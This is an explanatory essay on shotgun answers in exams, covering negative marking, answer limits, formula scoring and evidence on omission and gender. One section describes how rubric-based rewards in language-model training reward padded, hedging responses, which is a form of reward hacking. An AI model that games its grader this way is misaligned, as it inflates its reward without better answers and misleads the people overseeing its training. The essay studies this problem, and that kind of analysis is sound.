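# Negative marking, list rules and contradiction rules against shotgun answers, in exams and in rubric rewards

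## What a shotgun answer is and why counting correct items rewards it

Many exam questions ask for a set number of short answers and give a mark for each correct one. If wrong answers lose no marks, a candidate can gain by adding answers they don't believe. Exam boards and test makers have responded by deducting marks for wrong answers, limiting how many answers count, and refusing credit for answers that conflict. The same problem arises in machine learning, where developers train some language models on a reward that counts how many checklist items a response satisfies.

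Take the question "Name two magnetic materials", worth 2 marks. It is a worked example in the instructions to examiners at the front of AQA's *GCSE Chemistry 8462/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2023). AQA is one of the boards that set GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England sit at about sixteen. Suppose that a candidate is sure of iron, has no idea about any other metal, and writes "iron, copper, steel, tin, aluminium, nickel". A magnet attracts iron and steel but not aluminium, copper or tin, according to the answers in AQA's *GCSE Combined Science* (2020), and AQA's chemistry examiners credit nickel too. The list therefore holds three right answers and three wrong ones. An examiner who looks only for right answers gives it 2 marks, the most that the question carries. Had the candidate stopped at iron, the score would have been 1. (Under AQA's own rule for over-long lists, the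 six metals would earn nothing.)

### Why an extra answer never hurts

Hits-only marking adds one mark for each different correct item, up to a maximum, and deducts nothing for anything else. If a response has c different correct items and the maximum mark is M, the score is the smaller of c and M. An extra answer raises the score by one if it is correct, it is new, and the score is still below M. Otherwise the score stays the same, so adding answers can never lower it. The expected gain from an extra answer is the probability that it meets all three conditions, however small that is.

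For a candidate who knows only that iron is magnetic, two of the other five metals would earn the second mark. Adding one of the five at random gives an expected score of 1.4, adding two gives 1.7 and adding three gives 1.9. Adding four guarantees the second mark, since only three of the five are wrong. A candidate who already knows two magnetic metals neither gains nor loses by listing more. In game theory terms, listing everything weakly dominates every shorter answer, meaning that it does at least as well in every case and better in some. The candidate does not need to know how likely each metal is to be right.

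This makes the exam a worse measure of knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about magnetism but can name six common metals gets the same 2 marks as someone who knows two magnetic ones.

The argument assumes that extra answers take no time to write, though candidates have limited time. It also assumes that the candidate can produce a list containing the right answer, which is easy with common metals and much harder when the question asks for an explanation. And the examiner has to find the right answers among the wrong ones. On the OpenTuition forum, a candidate, amcphail (2016), asked about an accountancy exam that might ask for six weaknesses in a company's controls when the case contains more than six. The candidate wanted to know whether it was worth describing extra ones to make up for any that were wrong. Ken Garrett, a tutor on the site, replied that a candidate should provide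 six, but that a marker faced with nine points, two of them wrong, should read them all and find six correct ones. The only deterrent he mentioned was that the extra points might irritate the marker. This is one tutor's opinion and not an examining body's rule, but the practice he described is hits-only marking.

### Shotgun answers and what resembles them

A shotgun answer offers several possible answers so that at least one earns credit. The six metals are a shotgun answer because the candidate would not defend most of them and listed them to gain a mark.

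A blind guess differs from a shotgun answer because the candidate still risks being wrong. Suppose a question asks for two answers and a candidate writes "iron, tin", having picked tin at random. As with a shotgun answer, they have written something they don't believe, but they have given only the two answers requested, so they have no spare if tin is wrong. A long enough list would remove that risk.

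An honest statement of doubt is not a shotgun answer either. "Iron; possibly nickel, but I am not sure" shows the reader how far to trust each part. The list of six metals presents iron and tin as equally likely, which hides the one thing the candidate knows. Hits-only marking doesn't reward candidates for stating their doubts, since nickel earns the same mark with or without the hedge.

Thorough answers are the hardest to tell apart from shotgun answers. A student who writes "iron, steel, nickel, cobalt" when the question wants two answers has given too many, but means all four. If the same student had also written "tin", an examiner could not tell from the page whether it was an honest mistake or a hedge. AQA's *Supporting ITT* (2024), a guide to GCSE science assessment for trainee teachers, includes a similarly ambiguous script. In a matching question, the learner drew two lines from each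 method, and one line in each pair was right. The learner may have been hedging or may have misread the instruction. Counting only correct lines would have earned the learner marks, but AQA's examiners gave none.

Whether an answer is a shotgun answer depends on the candidate's intent, which examiners cannot mark. Any rule against shotgun answers therefore has to use things examiners can see, such as the number of answers, the errors among them, or a conflict between two of them. Such a rule will sometimes penalize a thorough candidate who made a mistake.

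Medical examiners had a related difficulty with the patient management problem, a long written case in which candidates responded on history taking, physical examination, investigations and diagnosis. Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills*, recall that its scoring often rewarded thorough data gathering rather than good decisions, and that the expected gap between junior and experienced doctors did not appear. They do not suggest that candidates were gaming the test, so this is evidence only about what a score can reward. A newer format, the key features problem, tests only the critical steps in a case and restricts the number of answers. One sample question asks for up to three clinical problems to focus on, and a candidate who lists four gets zero. Only one answer, dehydration, earns the mark, so a candidate can still list two wrong answers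 alongside it without losing the mark.

### Mark schemes and the room they leave

How much a candidate can gain from a long list depends on the mark scheme, the document that sets out which responses earn marks and how examiners should treat the rest. AQA's training video *Mark schemes* distinguishes objective, points-based and levels of response schemes, and *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) gives working definitions of the same types. An objective scheme gives the only answer examiners may accept, as in a multiple-choice item. A points-based scheme lists the points that deserve credit, usually one mark each, and the examiner looks for them in the candidate's words. A levels of response scheme describes several standards of answer, each with its own band of marks, and the examiner decides which description fits best.

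Shotgun answers arise under points-based marking, which is usually how questions that ask for a list are marked. *Levels of response questions*, a Hodder Education Magazines article on A-level exams (the ones that follow GCSEs), describes the usual practice as giving one mark for each correct point, up to a maximum, with slightly more points in the scheme than marks on offer. A question in AQA's 2023 chemistry paper gives 2 marks for any two of five observations, among them bubbles, floating and melting. Bramley's example is a question that asks for two types of rock and accepts igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The extra points are fair to candidates who have learned different parts of the subject, but they also raise the chance that an item in a shotgun answer earns a mark. In a training video, AQA warns about a question that asks for an explanation when its mark scheme credits a bare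 statement. Students may then write far more than they need, which may also raise the chance that they mention a creditable effect.

Points-based marking can still be a reasonable choice. Examiners have to mark many scripts, and a colleague quoted in the video argues that clear, simple schemes are likely to produce more reliable marking. Few schemes are simpler than counting correct points. The weakness appears when the scheme neither limits the number of attempts nor penalises wrong ones.

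Levels-based marking rewards listing everything much less, because the examiner judges the whole answer. On the same 2023 paper, a 4-mark question about copper gives 1 or 2 marks for any number of relevant but unlinked points, and 3 or 4 only if the student links some reasons logically. Padding can also lower the mark. AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019) includes a 9-mark media studies question whose lowest level covers analysis with "multiple inaccuracies or irrelevant points". In its guide for trainee teachers, AQA warns that learners who keep writing to fill the space may contradict themselves or add wrong statements that affect the quality of the whole answer. But it also urges them always to attempt these questions, since any relevant information may get them a mark, so some incentive to add points remains.

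In multiple-choice tests, the hits-only method is called number-right scoring, and the score is the number of correct answers. A candidate can normally choose only one option per item, so they cannot list several, but they can answer every item. An omission, meaning an item left blank or answered "don't know", scores nothing, while a blind guess among k equally likely options scores 1/k of a mark on average. Forty blind guesses on four-option items therefore score ten marks on average, and never less than forty omissions would. This is guessing rather than shotgun answering, but hits-only scoring rewards both because wrong answers lose no marks.

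### The defences

An examiner can deduct marks for wrong answers, so that an answer with little chance of being right loses more marks on average than it gains. This is usually called negative marking, the term used in Times Higher Education's *What is the right choice?* Formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers, is one version. An examiner can also limit how many answers count. Under the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada's *Thoracic surgery exam format*, a candidate who gives five answers to a question that asks for three has only the first three marked. Or an examiner can withhold credit for contradictory answers, such as when a candidate writes that a solution is both acidic and alkaline.

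These rules have different effects. The Canadian exam stops long lists without deducting marks for wrong answers, because a candidate gains nothing by adding a fourth or fifth answer. The candidate may still guess at the three that count. Deducting marks for errors discourages both guesses and surplus answers if the deduction is large enough. A rule against contradictions helps when the alternatives exclude one another. Applied literally, it would not affect the answer listing six metals, because "copper is magnetic" is false but does not contradict "iron is magnetic".

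### Rubric rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's responses a number called the reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. For a maths problem, the program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. For an open question, such as one in medicine, developers may use a rubric: a list of criteria written for that question, each with a weight. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula that allows negative weights for faults, but all the weights in the paper's own data were positive. The reward is then R = Σwₖgₖ / Σwₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. This is the weighted share of the criteria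 that the response satisfies. The denominator depends only on the rubric, so it does not grow with the length of the response. With equal weights, the numerator is the examiner's count of correct items. If every criterion asks for something to be present, and the grader applies it accurately, an extra sentence can raise the reward but never lower it, so the model is in the same position as the candidate with the six metals.

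The match is imperfect even when all the weights are positive, because a criterion can also require that something be absent or that the response's claims be true, and extra text can fail such a criterion. In a sample of rubrics for 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria carried 8.6% of the weight, while criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2%. A model also need not be planning to collect marks, as an exam candidate is. If responses with more possible answers earn more reward, training makes them more common, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to hedge.

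## The correction for guessing and the assumptions it rests on

The best-known way of penalizing wrong answers is formula scoring, also called the correction for guessing. It is used in multiple-choice tests, where a test maker can calculate in advance what a blind guess will score on average.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that each item has k options, one of them right, and that on every item a candidate either knows the answer or picks an option at random. On average one random pick in k is right, so there are k − 1 unlucky guesses for each lucky one. An examiner who counts W wrong answers can therefore estimate that luck produced another W/(k − 1) right ones. Subtracting these from the number right, R, gives the formula score:

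S = R − W/(k − 1)

An omission neither adds nor subtracts anything.

Suppose a candidate knows 60 answers on a test of 100 five-option items and guesses the other 40. Eight of the guesses should be right and 32 wrong, which makes 68 right answers. The formula score is 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number of answers the candidate knew. A candidate with the same knowledge who left the 40 items blank would also score 60, whereas number-right scoring would put the guesser eight marks ahead.

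These figures are averages. If 12 of the 40 guesses are right, the candidate has 72 right and 28 wrong and scores 65. If only 4 are right, the score is 55. The formula removes the average gain from guessing but not the effect of each candidate's luck. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, also notes that zero is the most likely score for someone who guesses throughout a two-option test, but that most guessers will score something else. The book's main remedy is to use more items, which narrows the range of scores that guessing can produce relative to the range that knowledge can produce.

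### Where the formula came from

Frary's *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (1988) reports that critics of the first multiple-choice tests regarded marks gained by guessing as ill-gotten. They also thought the scores were too high, because candidates did worse on comparable short-answer tests. Correcting for guessing lowered the scores to a more familiar level.

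Right-minus-wrong scoring came first, for items with two options (k = 2), where the general formula reduces to R − W. American psychologists used it in the Army Alpha, a written test for First World War recruits and, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Archives* (2002), the first intelligence test given on a large scale. They subtracted wrong answers only on the parts with two options, and counted right answers on the rest. A review of scoring methods by Kanzow and colleagues, *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (2023), traces R − W in the research literature to a 1920 article by McCall, and the general formula to Holzinger in 1924.

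George Miller of the University of Oklahoma extended the correction for guessing to questions with more than two options in *Formulas for Scoring Tests in Which the Maximum Amount of Chance Is Determined* (Miller, 1925). He started from the principle that a test paper no better than chance should score zero. The Army Alpha did not follow this principle, and Miller calculated that a recruit who marked answers blindly on three of its parts could expect 25 points, enough for a grade of C−. On one part with 40 four-option questions, a recruit who answered 36 and got 27 wrong received 9 points under the official rules. Miller's formula gives zero, because guessing on 36 such questions would produce 9 right answers on average.

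Miller also dealt with a shotgun answer. Suppose a question lists 15 items, five of them right, and tells the candidate to mark five. A candidate who marks all 15 includes every right item but shows no knowledge, so Miller wanted the score to be zero. That means deducting half a mark for each of the ten extra choices. A candidate who marks seven items, including all five right ones, loses one mark and scores 4. Like the correction for guessing, this rule sets the score for a response that requires no knowledge and scales the penalty to match.

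### When an answer is worth giving

Let a right answer earn one mark, a wrong answer lose c marks and an omission score nothing. If a candidate's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This equals zero, the value of an omission, when

p = c/(1 + c)

This is the break-even probability. A candidate who wants the highest expected score should answer if their chance of being right is above it and leave the item blank if it is below. Under the standard formula, c is 1/(k − 1), so the break-even probability is 1/k, or one in five for a five-option item. Under right-minus-wrong scoring, c is 1 and the break-even probability is one half, however many options there are. If a test took off three marks for each error, the break-even probability would be 75%.

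A blind guess among k options has a 1/k chance of being right, so the standard formula makes it worth the same as an omission on average and gives the candidate no reason to prefer either. *Multiple-choice math tests* (Andrà and Magnano, 2011) quotes Budescu and Bar-Hillel's 1993 argument that a penalty meant to discourage guessing must exceed 1/(k − 1).

Some candidates even have a reason to guess blindly. Someone who knows 55 answers on the 100-item test and needs a formula score of 60 to pass will fail if they leave the other 45 blank. If they guess all 45, their expected score is still 55, but they pass if at least 13 guesses are right, which happens about one time in ten. A quiz question in Frary's unit covers this situation, and the correct answer is that a candidate who needs a score well above their ability should guess at every opportunity.

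A candidate who can rule out even one option gains on average by guessing among the rest. If j of the k options remain and all are equally likely, a guess is worth (k − j)/(j(k − 1)) under the standard formula. The figures for a five-option item are:

| Options remaining | Number-right scoring | Standard formula | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
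| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gains from a single item are small, but they add up. In one of Frary's examples a candidate doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option items but can rule out one option on each. Guessing among the remaining three should give 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 1⅔ marks over leaving them blank. With 24 five-option items and two options ruled out on each, the gain is 4 marks.

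Right-minus-wrong scoring on five-option items, by contrast, does deter blind guesses. It also deters candidates who know enough to narrow the choice to three options, because they would lose a third of a mark on average by guessing among them. A penalty well above the level needed to deter blind guessing will also deter some informed guessing.

Test makers have tried many other values. Kanzow and colleagues searched 258 sources and collected 21 ways of scoring a single item, with scores ranging from 1 mark down to −3. Two of these methods, for two-option items, give 0.7 of a mark for an omission. Combined with a one-mark deduction for a wrong answer, this raises the break-even probability to 0.85. At the other extreme, a 2007 method that its inventors named "fair penalty" gives 1 − 1/k for a wrong answer (0.8 of a mark on a five-option item) and nothing for an omission, so candidates should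 never leave an item blank.

The catalogue's entry for Miller appears to be a misreading. Kanzow and colleagues credit Miller with the rule R − kW/(k − 1), which has a far larger penalty than the standard formula. Miller did subtract kW/(k − 1), but from the number of items attempted, R + W, which gives the standard formula, R − W/(k − 1).

The same knowledge can produce very different percentage scores under different scoring rules. Kanzow and colleagues calculated the expected result for a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest. On five-option items, it ranges from −60% to 92%, depending on the method. The standard formula is the only one that keeps the relationship between knowledge and expected score the same whatever the number of options. However, the calculation assumes that candidates never omit an item, so it leaves out the choice that a penalty is meant to influence.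 Kanzow and colleagues recommend counting right answers and allowing for guessing when setting the pass mark, partly because they see no good reason to discourage candidates from answering, and partly because the law in some countries, such as Germany, may not permit deductions.

### Different rules, same ranking

Some of these rules differ only in appearance. If a test gives one mark for a right answer, deducts c for a wrong one and gives nothing for an omission, then adding c marks for every item on the paper and dividing the total by 1 + c leaves a right answer worth one mark, a wrong answer worth nothing and an omission worth c/(1 + c). Every candidate's total is adjusted in the same way, so the ranking is unchanged. Deducting marks for errors is therefore equivalent to giving credit for omissions, and that credit equals the break-even probability. *Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false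 questions* states the general result that changing the size of the penalty affects only the reward for unanswered questions.

A test maker who doesn't want to deduct marks can instead give 1/k of a mark for each omission. The score is then R + O/k, where O is the number of omissions, and it ranks candidates in the same order as the standard formula. On the 100-item test, the candidate who knows 60 answers and leaves 40 blank scores 60 + 8 = 68, which is what the guesser would get on average. In general, the new score is ((k − 1)S + N)/k, where N is the number of items.

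This equivalence holds for a given set of answer sheets, but candidates might not fill in the same sheets under both rules. A candidate with no idea of the answer to a five-option item can omit it or guess. Under the penalty rule, omitting scores 0 and guessing scores 1 or −0.25. Under the omission rule, omitting scores 0.2 and guessing scores 1 or 0. Omitting and guessing have the same average score under each rule, but the rules differ in the score for omitting and in the spread of scores from guessing, which may matter to a candidate who dislikes risk. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal, in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, modelled the decision and found that the two rules are equivalent only if candidates are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average score and not about its spread. They also showed how to modify the rules to make them equivalent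 even for risk-averse candidates.

If nobody leaves any blanks, the correction changes no one's position. Every item is then either right or wrong, so W = N − R, and

S = (kR − N)/(k − 1)

For 100 five-option items, the corrected score is 1.25R − 25, so 68 right answers become 60 and 84 become 80. The correction never ranks a candidate above someone with more right answers. It would make a fixed pass mark of 60 harder to reach, but the test maker could get the same effect without it by requiring 68 right answers.

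Frary gives a broader version that allows omissions. Suppose candidates answer every item under number-right scoring, and under formula scoring answer at least the items on which they can rule out an option. Then each candidate's expected formula score is the same linear function of their expected number-right score, because the two answer sheets differ only on items where the candidate knows nothing, and on those items guessing and omitting have the same expected formula score. Frary concludes that formula scoring cannot provide basically different information about ability.

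Miller noticed in 1925 that the equivalence holds only within a test whose items all have the same number of options. If an examiner adds a true-false section to a five-option section, a blind guesser expects half the marks on the true-false section and a fifth on the other, and a total of right answers combines these unequal gains from guessing. Correcting each section first brings the blind guesser's expected score to zero on both. Frary's version corrects each item separately, deducting 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer to an item with k options, though few test makers could do this in practice before computers.

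### The argument for formula scoring and its premises

The traditional argument assumes that candidates either know an answer or guess among all the options, that they leave an item blank when they don't know the answer, and that they understand and follow the instructions. If all three assumptions were true, nobody would guess, and a score would be the number of answers the candidate knew.

The assumption that candidates either know the answer or guess is the easiest to attack. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, a report for the American test maker Educational Testing Service, called it "usually totally implausible". Candidates often know something about an item without knowing the answer. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, had already listed partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options among the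 factors involved, along with habits of choosing certain positions on the page. E. F. Lindquist proposed replacing the formulas with a more realistic and empirical approach in *Some Notes on Corrections for Guessing and Related Problems*, a paper he wrote in the 1950s that was later published as Lindquist and Hoover (2015).

Wrong answers can also come from false beliefs. Suppose that a candidate knows 68 answers on the 100-item test and is confidently mistaken about the other 32. The formula gives 60, just as it does for the candidate who knew 60 and guessed 40. A marker cannot tell the two apart from their answer sheets, and the mistaken candidate loses eight marks earned through knowledge. Andrà and Magnano expect such mistakes to be common in mathematics, where test writers often choose wrong options to match the results of typical errors. They compared statistical models of entrance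 tests at the University of Turin, which had four-option items and no penalty. For the mathematics tests, a model that gave every candidate at least a 25% chance of answering each item correctly produced less reliable estimates than a model without this minimum, but for vocabulary and grammar items it produced more reliable ones.

A defender of the formula can give up the know-or-guess claim and keep part of the argument. A candidate who narrows 40 items to two options each and guesses will score 15 marks on them on average, and the defender can regard these as part marks for partial knowledge. But the defender can no longer say that the score estimates the number of answers known, which is why Frary considers "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. A corrected score doesn't approximate the score on a comparable fill-in-the-blank test either, because candidates can recognise answers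 that they could not have produced.

The standard formula gives ignorant candidates no incentive to leave items blank, since a blank and a blind guess earn the same score on average. They need some other reason, such as the instructions, a dislike of risk or a mistaken belief that blind guesses lose marks on average. If they guess anyway, their scores are still right on average but again include luck. The correction also has little effect when few candidates are wholly ignorant of many items, as Frary expects in most classroom tests. Frary sees a better case for it in tests taken at speed. Under number-right scoring, candidates who are running out of time should mark the remaining items at random, which adds luck to the scores, whereas under formula scoring they lose nothing on average by stopping. Formula scoring is also promising for very hard tests with a low pass mark.

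The remaining claim, that candidates follow instructions, depends largely on what the instructions are. Test makers used to tell candidates not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out that this gave an advantage to those who disobeyed. In Frary's example of 15 four-option items, an obedient candidate scores 1⅔ marks less than an equally able one who disobeys. Davis proposed telling candidates to answer even when unsure, especially if they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to omit an item only if they would otherwise be guessing wildly among all the choices.

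With that wording, most candidates no longer lose marks on average by following the instruction. But they must judge how much they know about each item under time pressure. Some will spend so long deciding that they do not reach questions they could have answered. Others omit items on which they have useful knowledge, because they are timid or believe that the penalty is there to punish guessing. Andrà and Magnano object that a candidate who honestly leaves blank whatever they cannot solve scores lower than a clever guesser, which is the unfairness that many supporters of the penalty want to prevent.

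The correction can also reward caution when it shouldn't. A candidate who wrongly rules out the correct option and then guesses among the others, as instructed, always loses 1/(k − 1), while a timid candidate with the same false belief leaves the item blank and loses nothing.

### Lord's defence

Frederic Lord agreed with the critics that candidates don't simply know or guess, but he still defended formula scoring. His defence, set out in the 1974 report and a 1975 article, compares two answer sheets from the same candidate, one completed under formula-scoring directions and the other under number-right directions. Lord assumed that the sheets differ only where the candidate left blanks on the formula-scored sheet, and that the number-right sheet has random guesses in those places.

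This assumption allows any amount of partial knowledge on the items the candidate answers. Whether they worked out an answer, eliminated two options or followed a hunch makes no difference, because those answers appear on both sheets. The assumption requires only that the candidate would do no better than chance on the items left blank.

Under the standard formula, a random guess scores 1 with probability 1/k and −1/(k − 1) otherwise, so its mean is zero and its variance is 1/(k − 1). If a candidate would omit m items, filling them in at random instead does not change the expected formula score but adds m/(k − 1) to its variance. When candidates leave no blanks, the formula and the number of right answers rank them in the same order, so this extra variance is a disadvantage of number-right scoring that formula scoring avoids when candidates omit those items.

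If a candidate knows 60 of 100 answers and omits the other 40, the formula score is exactly 60. If the candidate guesses those 40 at random, the score still averages 60, but with a variance of 40/4 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Roughly a third of candidates who guess this way would score more than three marks away from 60 through luck. Since the guesses carry no information about ability, omitting them can only make the score more precise. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a dissertation abstract, states that if the assumption holds and there are any omissions, formula scores are more reliable than number-right scores.

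Andrà and Magnano reply that formula scoring is pointless if Lord's assumption is true, because the two expected scores are linearly related. They are right about the averages, but Lord's argument concerns the scatter around them. Two scores can have equivalent averages while luck affects one more than the other. The objection would succeed only if candidates took so many tests that their luck averaged out.

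It is harder to say how much the extra precision is worth. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated how far random guessing lowers a test's validity, meaning how well its scores correlate with what they should predict, though only for a rather restricted situation. Giving up formula scoring generally reduced the correlation only slightly. But a test with less luck in it can reach the same validity with fewer items, and the loss was not necessarily small when Lord expressed it as a change in test length. The benefit should also vary with ability, since weaker candidates have more items to omit. Lord (1974), in *Relative Efficiency of Number-Right and Formula Scores*, derived a way to estimate the relative precision of the two scores at each ability level.

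The correction is weakest when candidates know something about the items they leave blank. Suppose the candidate would have answered 30% of the 40 omitted items correctly instead of 20%. Each answer would have been worth 0.3 − 0.7/4 = 0.125 marks on average, so the candidate loses an expected 5 marks by leaving them blank. A bolder candidate with the same knowledge answers everything and expects 65, while the cautious one gets 60. Formula scoring has removed a random error with a standard deviation of 3.2 marks but introduced a systematic difference of 5 marks that depends on temperament.

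A longer test makes that trade worse. With four times as many items of the same kind, the cautious candidate omits 160 and loses 20 marks, still 5% of the total. The random error from guessing would only double, to 6.3 marks, so it would halve as a share of the total. This fits a theoretical model that the Paris School of Economics describes. In that model, an examiner with a large sample of questions should deduct marks for blanks, because the examiner estimates ability better when everyone answers. With a small sample, an omission should earn a positive mark. The two standard methods have similar measurement errors in the model.

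Other theoretical work favours penalties more strongly. *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* found in simulations that the best penalty was relatively high, because the disadvantage to risk-averse candidates was small compared with the measurement error the penalty prevented. This held under both the know-or-guess model and partial knowledge, and when the test had a pass mark. The result depends on how the simulated candidates decide what to omit. Lord's defence depends on what real candidates know about the items they leave blank, and in 1974 he called for empirical studies of this.

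## How candidates respond to a guessing penalty

Under a guessing penalty, a candidate's score depends on their willingness to answer as well as their knowledge. An informed guess gains marks on average, so a candidate who makes one can expect a higher score than an equally knowledgeable candidate who leaves the item blank. The University of Antwerp, in advice for its teachers, calls this the "willingness-to-gamble effect" and says the formula corrects too much for students who hesitate to guess and too little for those who gamble.

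The penalty is also easy to misread. On a four-option item the break-even probability is 25%, so a student who is 40% sure gains 0.2 marks on average by answering. Yet the university tells teachers that the correction encourages students to answer only if they are at least relatively certain, since they would otherwise lose points. Examiners can make the penalty sound worse than it is. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* (Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1976 study by Harden and colleagues in which students tended to leave blanks when examiners stressed that the penalty was severe.

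### The decision-theoretic critique

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that omitting an item never gives a candidate a higher expected score than choosing the option they think most likely. The probabilities that a candidate gives to the k options add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/k, which is the break-even probability under the formula. Following an instruction not to guess therefore cannot raise a candidate's expected score and may lower it.

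The proof assumes that candidates judge their own chances correctly. When they don't, underconfidence and overconfidence affect their scores very differently. Suppose a candidate's best answer to a five-option item has a 40% chance of being right, which makes it worth 0.25 marks on average. A candidate who mistakes this hunch for a blind guess may leave the item blank and lose those expected marks. A candidate who has no useful knowledge but feels 60% sure will answer and break even on average, so the overconfidence doesn't lower their expected score.

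Overconfident candidates lose marks when their choices are worse than chance, perhaps because a wrong option matches a common misconception. If a candidate's preferred option has only a 10% chance of being right, answering loses an eighth of a mark on average. For this reason, Budescu and Bar-Hillel consider even the advice to answer with partial knowledge problematic, though generally beneficial. Overconfident candidates lose more under a heavier penalty. Under right-minus-wrong scoring, a candidate who feels 60% sure but has a 40% chance of being right will answer and lose a fifth of a mark on average.

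Candidates may also care about more than their average score. Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, asked people how certain they would need to be before answering in various hypothetical tests. Prospect theory holds that people judge results as gains or losses and feel losses more strongly. If a candidate minds losing a mark twice as much as they value gaining one, their own break-even probability on a five-option item rises from 20% to 33%.

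Budescu and Bar-Hillel end by endorsing number-right scoring. A candidate then only has to choose the most likely option, without judging how likely it is or whether the risk is worth taking. But this lets in the luck that Lord wanted to keep out of the score. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much candidates know about the items they would otherwise leave blank.

### What candidates know about the items they omit

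Lord's defence of formula scoring assumes that candidates would do no better than chance on the items they omit. Cross and Frary (1977) responded to his call for evidence by testing this assumption in *An Empirical Test of Lord's Theoretical Results regarding Formula Scoring*, and several other researchers also tested it. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* combined the designs of these studies and added some deliberately obscure items, as well as questions about how candidates decided what to omit. The results prompted further study of "omissiveness", a candidate's tendency to leave items blank under formula-scoring directions.

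The most direct way to measure what candidates lose by leaving items blank is to have them go back and answer those items. In a 1999 study by Muijtjens and colleagues, medical students at Maastricht University in the Netherlands took two true-false tests. They first answered each item "true", "false" or "don't know", and then replaced every "don't know" with "true" or "false". Their success rate on the replaced answers was 4.5% higher than random guessing would give on one test and 5.9% higher on the other. These answers raised the average score, counted as right minus wrong, by 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points. The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, so the average student had lost between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation by choosing "don't know".

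Lord's assumption was therefore false for these students, but only slightly, because they knew only a little about the items they had omitted. Students who choose "don't know" more often lose more, so the loss can affect the ranking. Leite-Mendes and colleagues cite the Maastricht study as evidence that the formula penalises students who are less willing to take risks.

A 1954 study by Sherriffs and Boomer suggests a larger effect for some candidates. It compared students using a personality scale on which high scorers tend to be anxious, introverted and low in self-esteem. According to Leite-Mendes and colleagues, the high scorers omitted more items, including some they knew the answer to, and formula scoring put them at a disadvantage even after controlling for knowledge of the course.

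### Gender and omission

Most research on who skips questions compares women with men, because many studies have found women more averse to risk. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave participants practice questions from an American history exam and varied whether wrong answers lost marks. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Among participants with the same level of knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

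Researchers disagree about why women tend to skip more questions than men. In Baldiga's experiment, differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy* (2021) argues that women do not lack confidence and respond exactly as any risk-averse person should. However, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that on Turkey's university admissions test, women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk would not by itself explain that reversal. The International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* also reports a pattern of skipped questions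 in male-dominated subjects such as physics and mathematics, and suggests that stereotyped beliefs contribute to it.

A gap in omissions can produce only a small gap in scores. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, used about 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics tests. On half the questions an omission earned some credit, and on the other half it scored the same as a wrong answer. An earlier version of the study reported that girls omitted more even when omissions earned nothing, by 0.17 standard deviations, and that credit for omissions widened the gap by a further 0.14. Girls' scores fell behind by only an additional 0.05 standard deviations, but this lowered them by about ten places in the ranking.

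The largest field evidence comes from Chile. Its university entrance exam, the PSU, used to deduct a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, the standard penalty for five-option items. CRUCH, the council of Chilean university heads, proposed dropping the deduction from the exam that students would sit in 2014 (*Council of Rectors proposes changes for PSU 2014*). The council wanted to measure knowledge and skills without the pressure of deciding whether to skip a question, according to CRUCH's *PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*. The consulting firm Pearson had recommended the change in a 2013 evaluation.

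Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, compared results from before and after Chile removed its penalty. Women had skipped many more questions than men, and the reform reduced this gap. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly in mathematics, social science and chemistry. This is strong evidence that penalties affect skipping, because the reform applied to a whole country and the results affected candidates' futures. It is less clear which candidates a penalty disadvantages most. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, summarise theoretical work by Espinosa and Gardeazabal, who concluded that negative marking mostly disadvantages risk-averse students with little knowledge. In Chile, by contrast, the score gap narrowed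 mainly among high-performing candidates.

Evidence from selection exams in two other countries is also divided. Vanderoost and colleagues report Pekkarinen's 2015 finding that women taking Finnish university entrance exams skipped more questions than was best for their chances of admission. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) examined the 2019 exam that Spain uses to select doctors for specialist training, and concluded that the women who could have chosen to answer more questions were probably not those with the best results.

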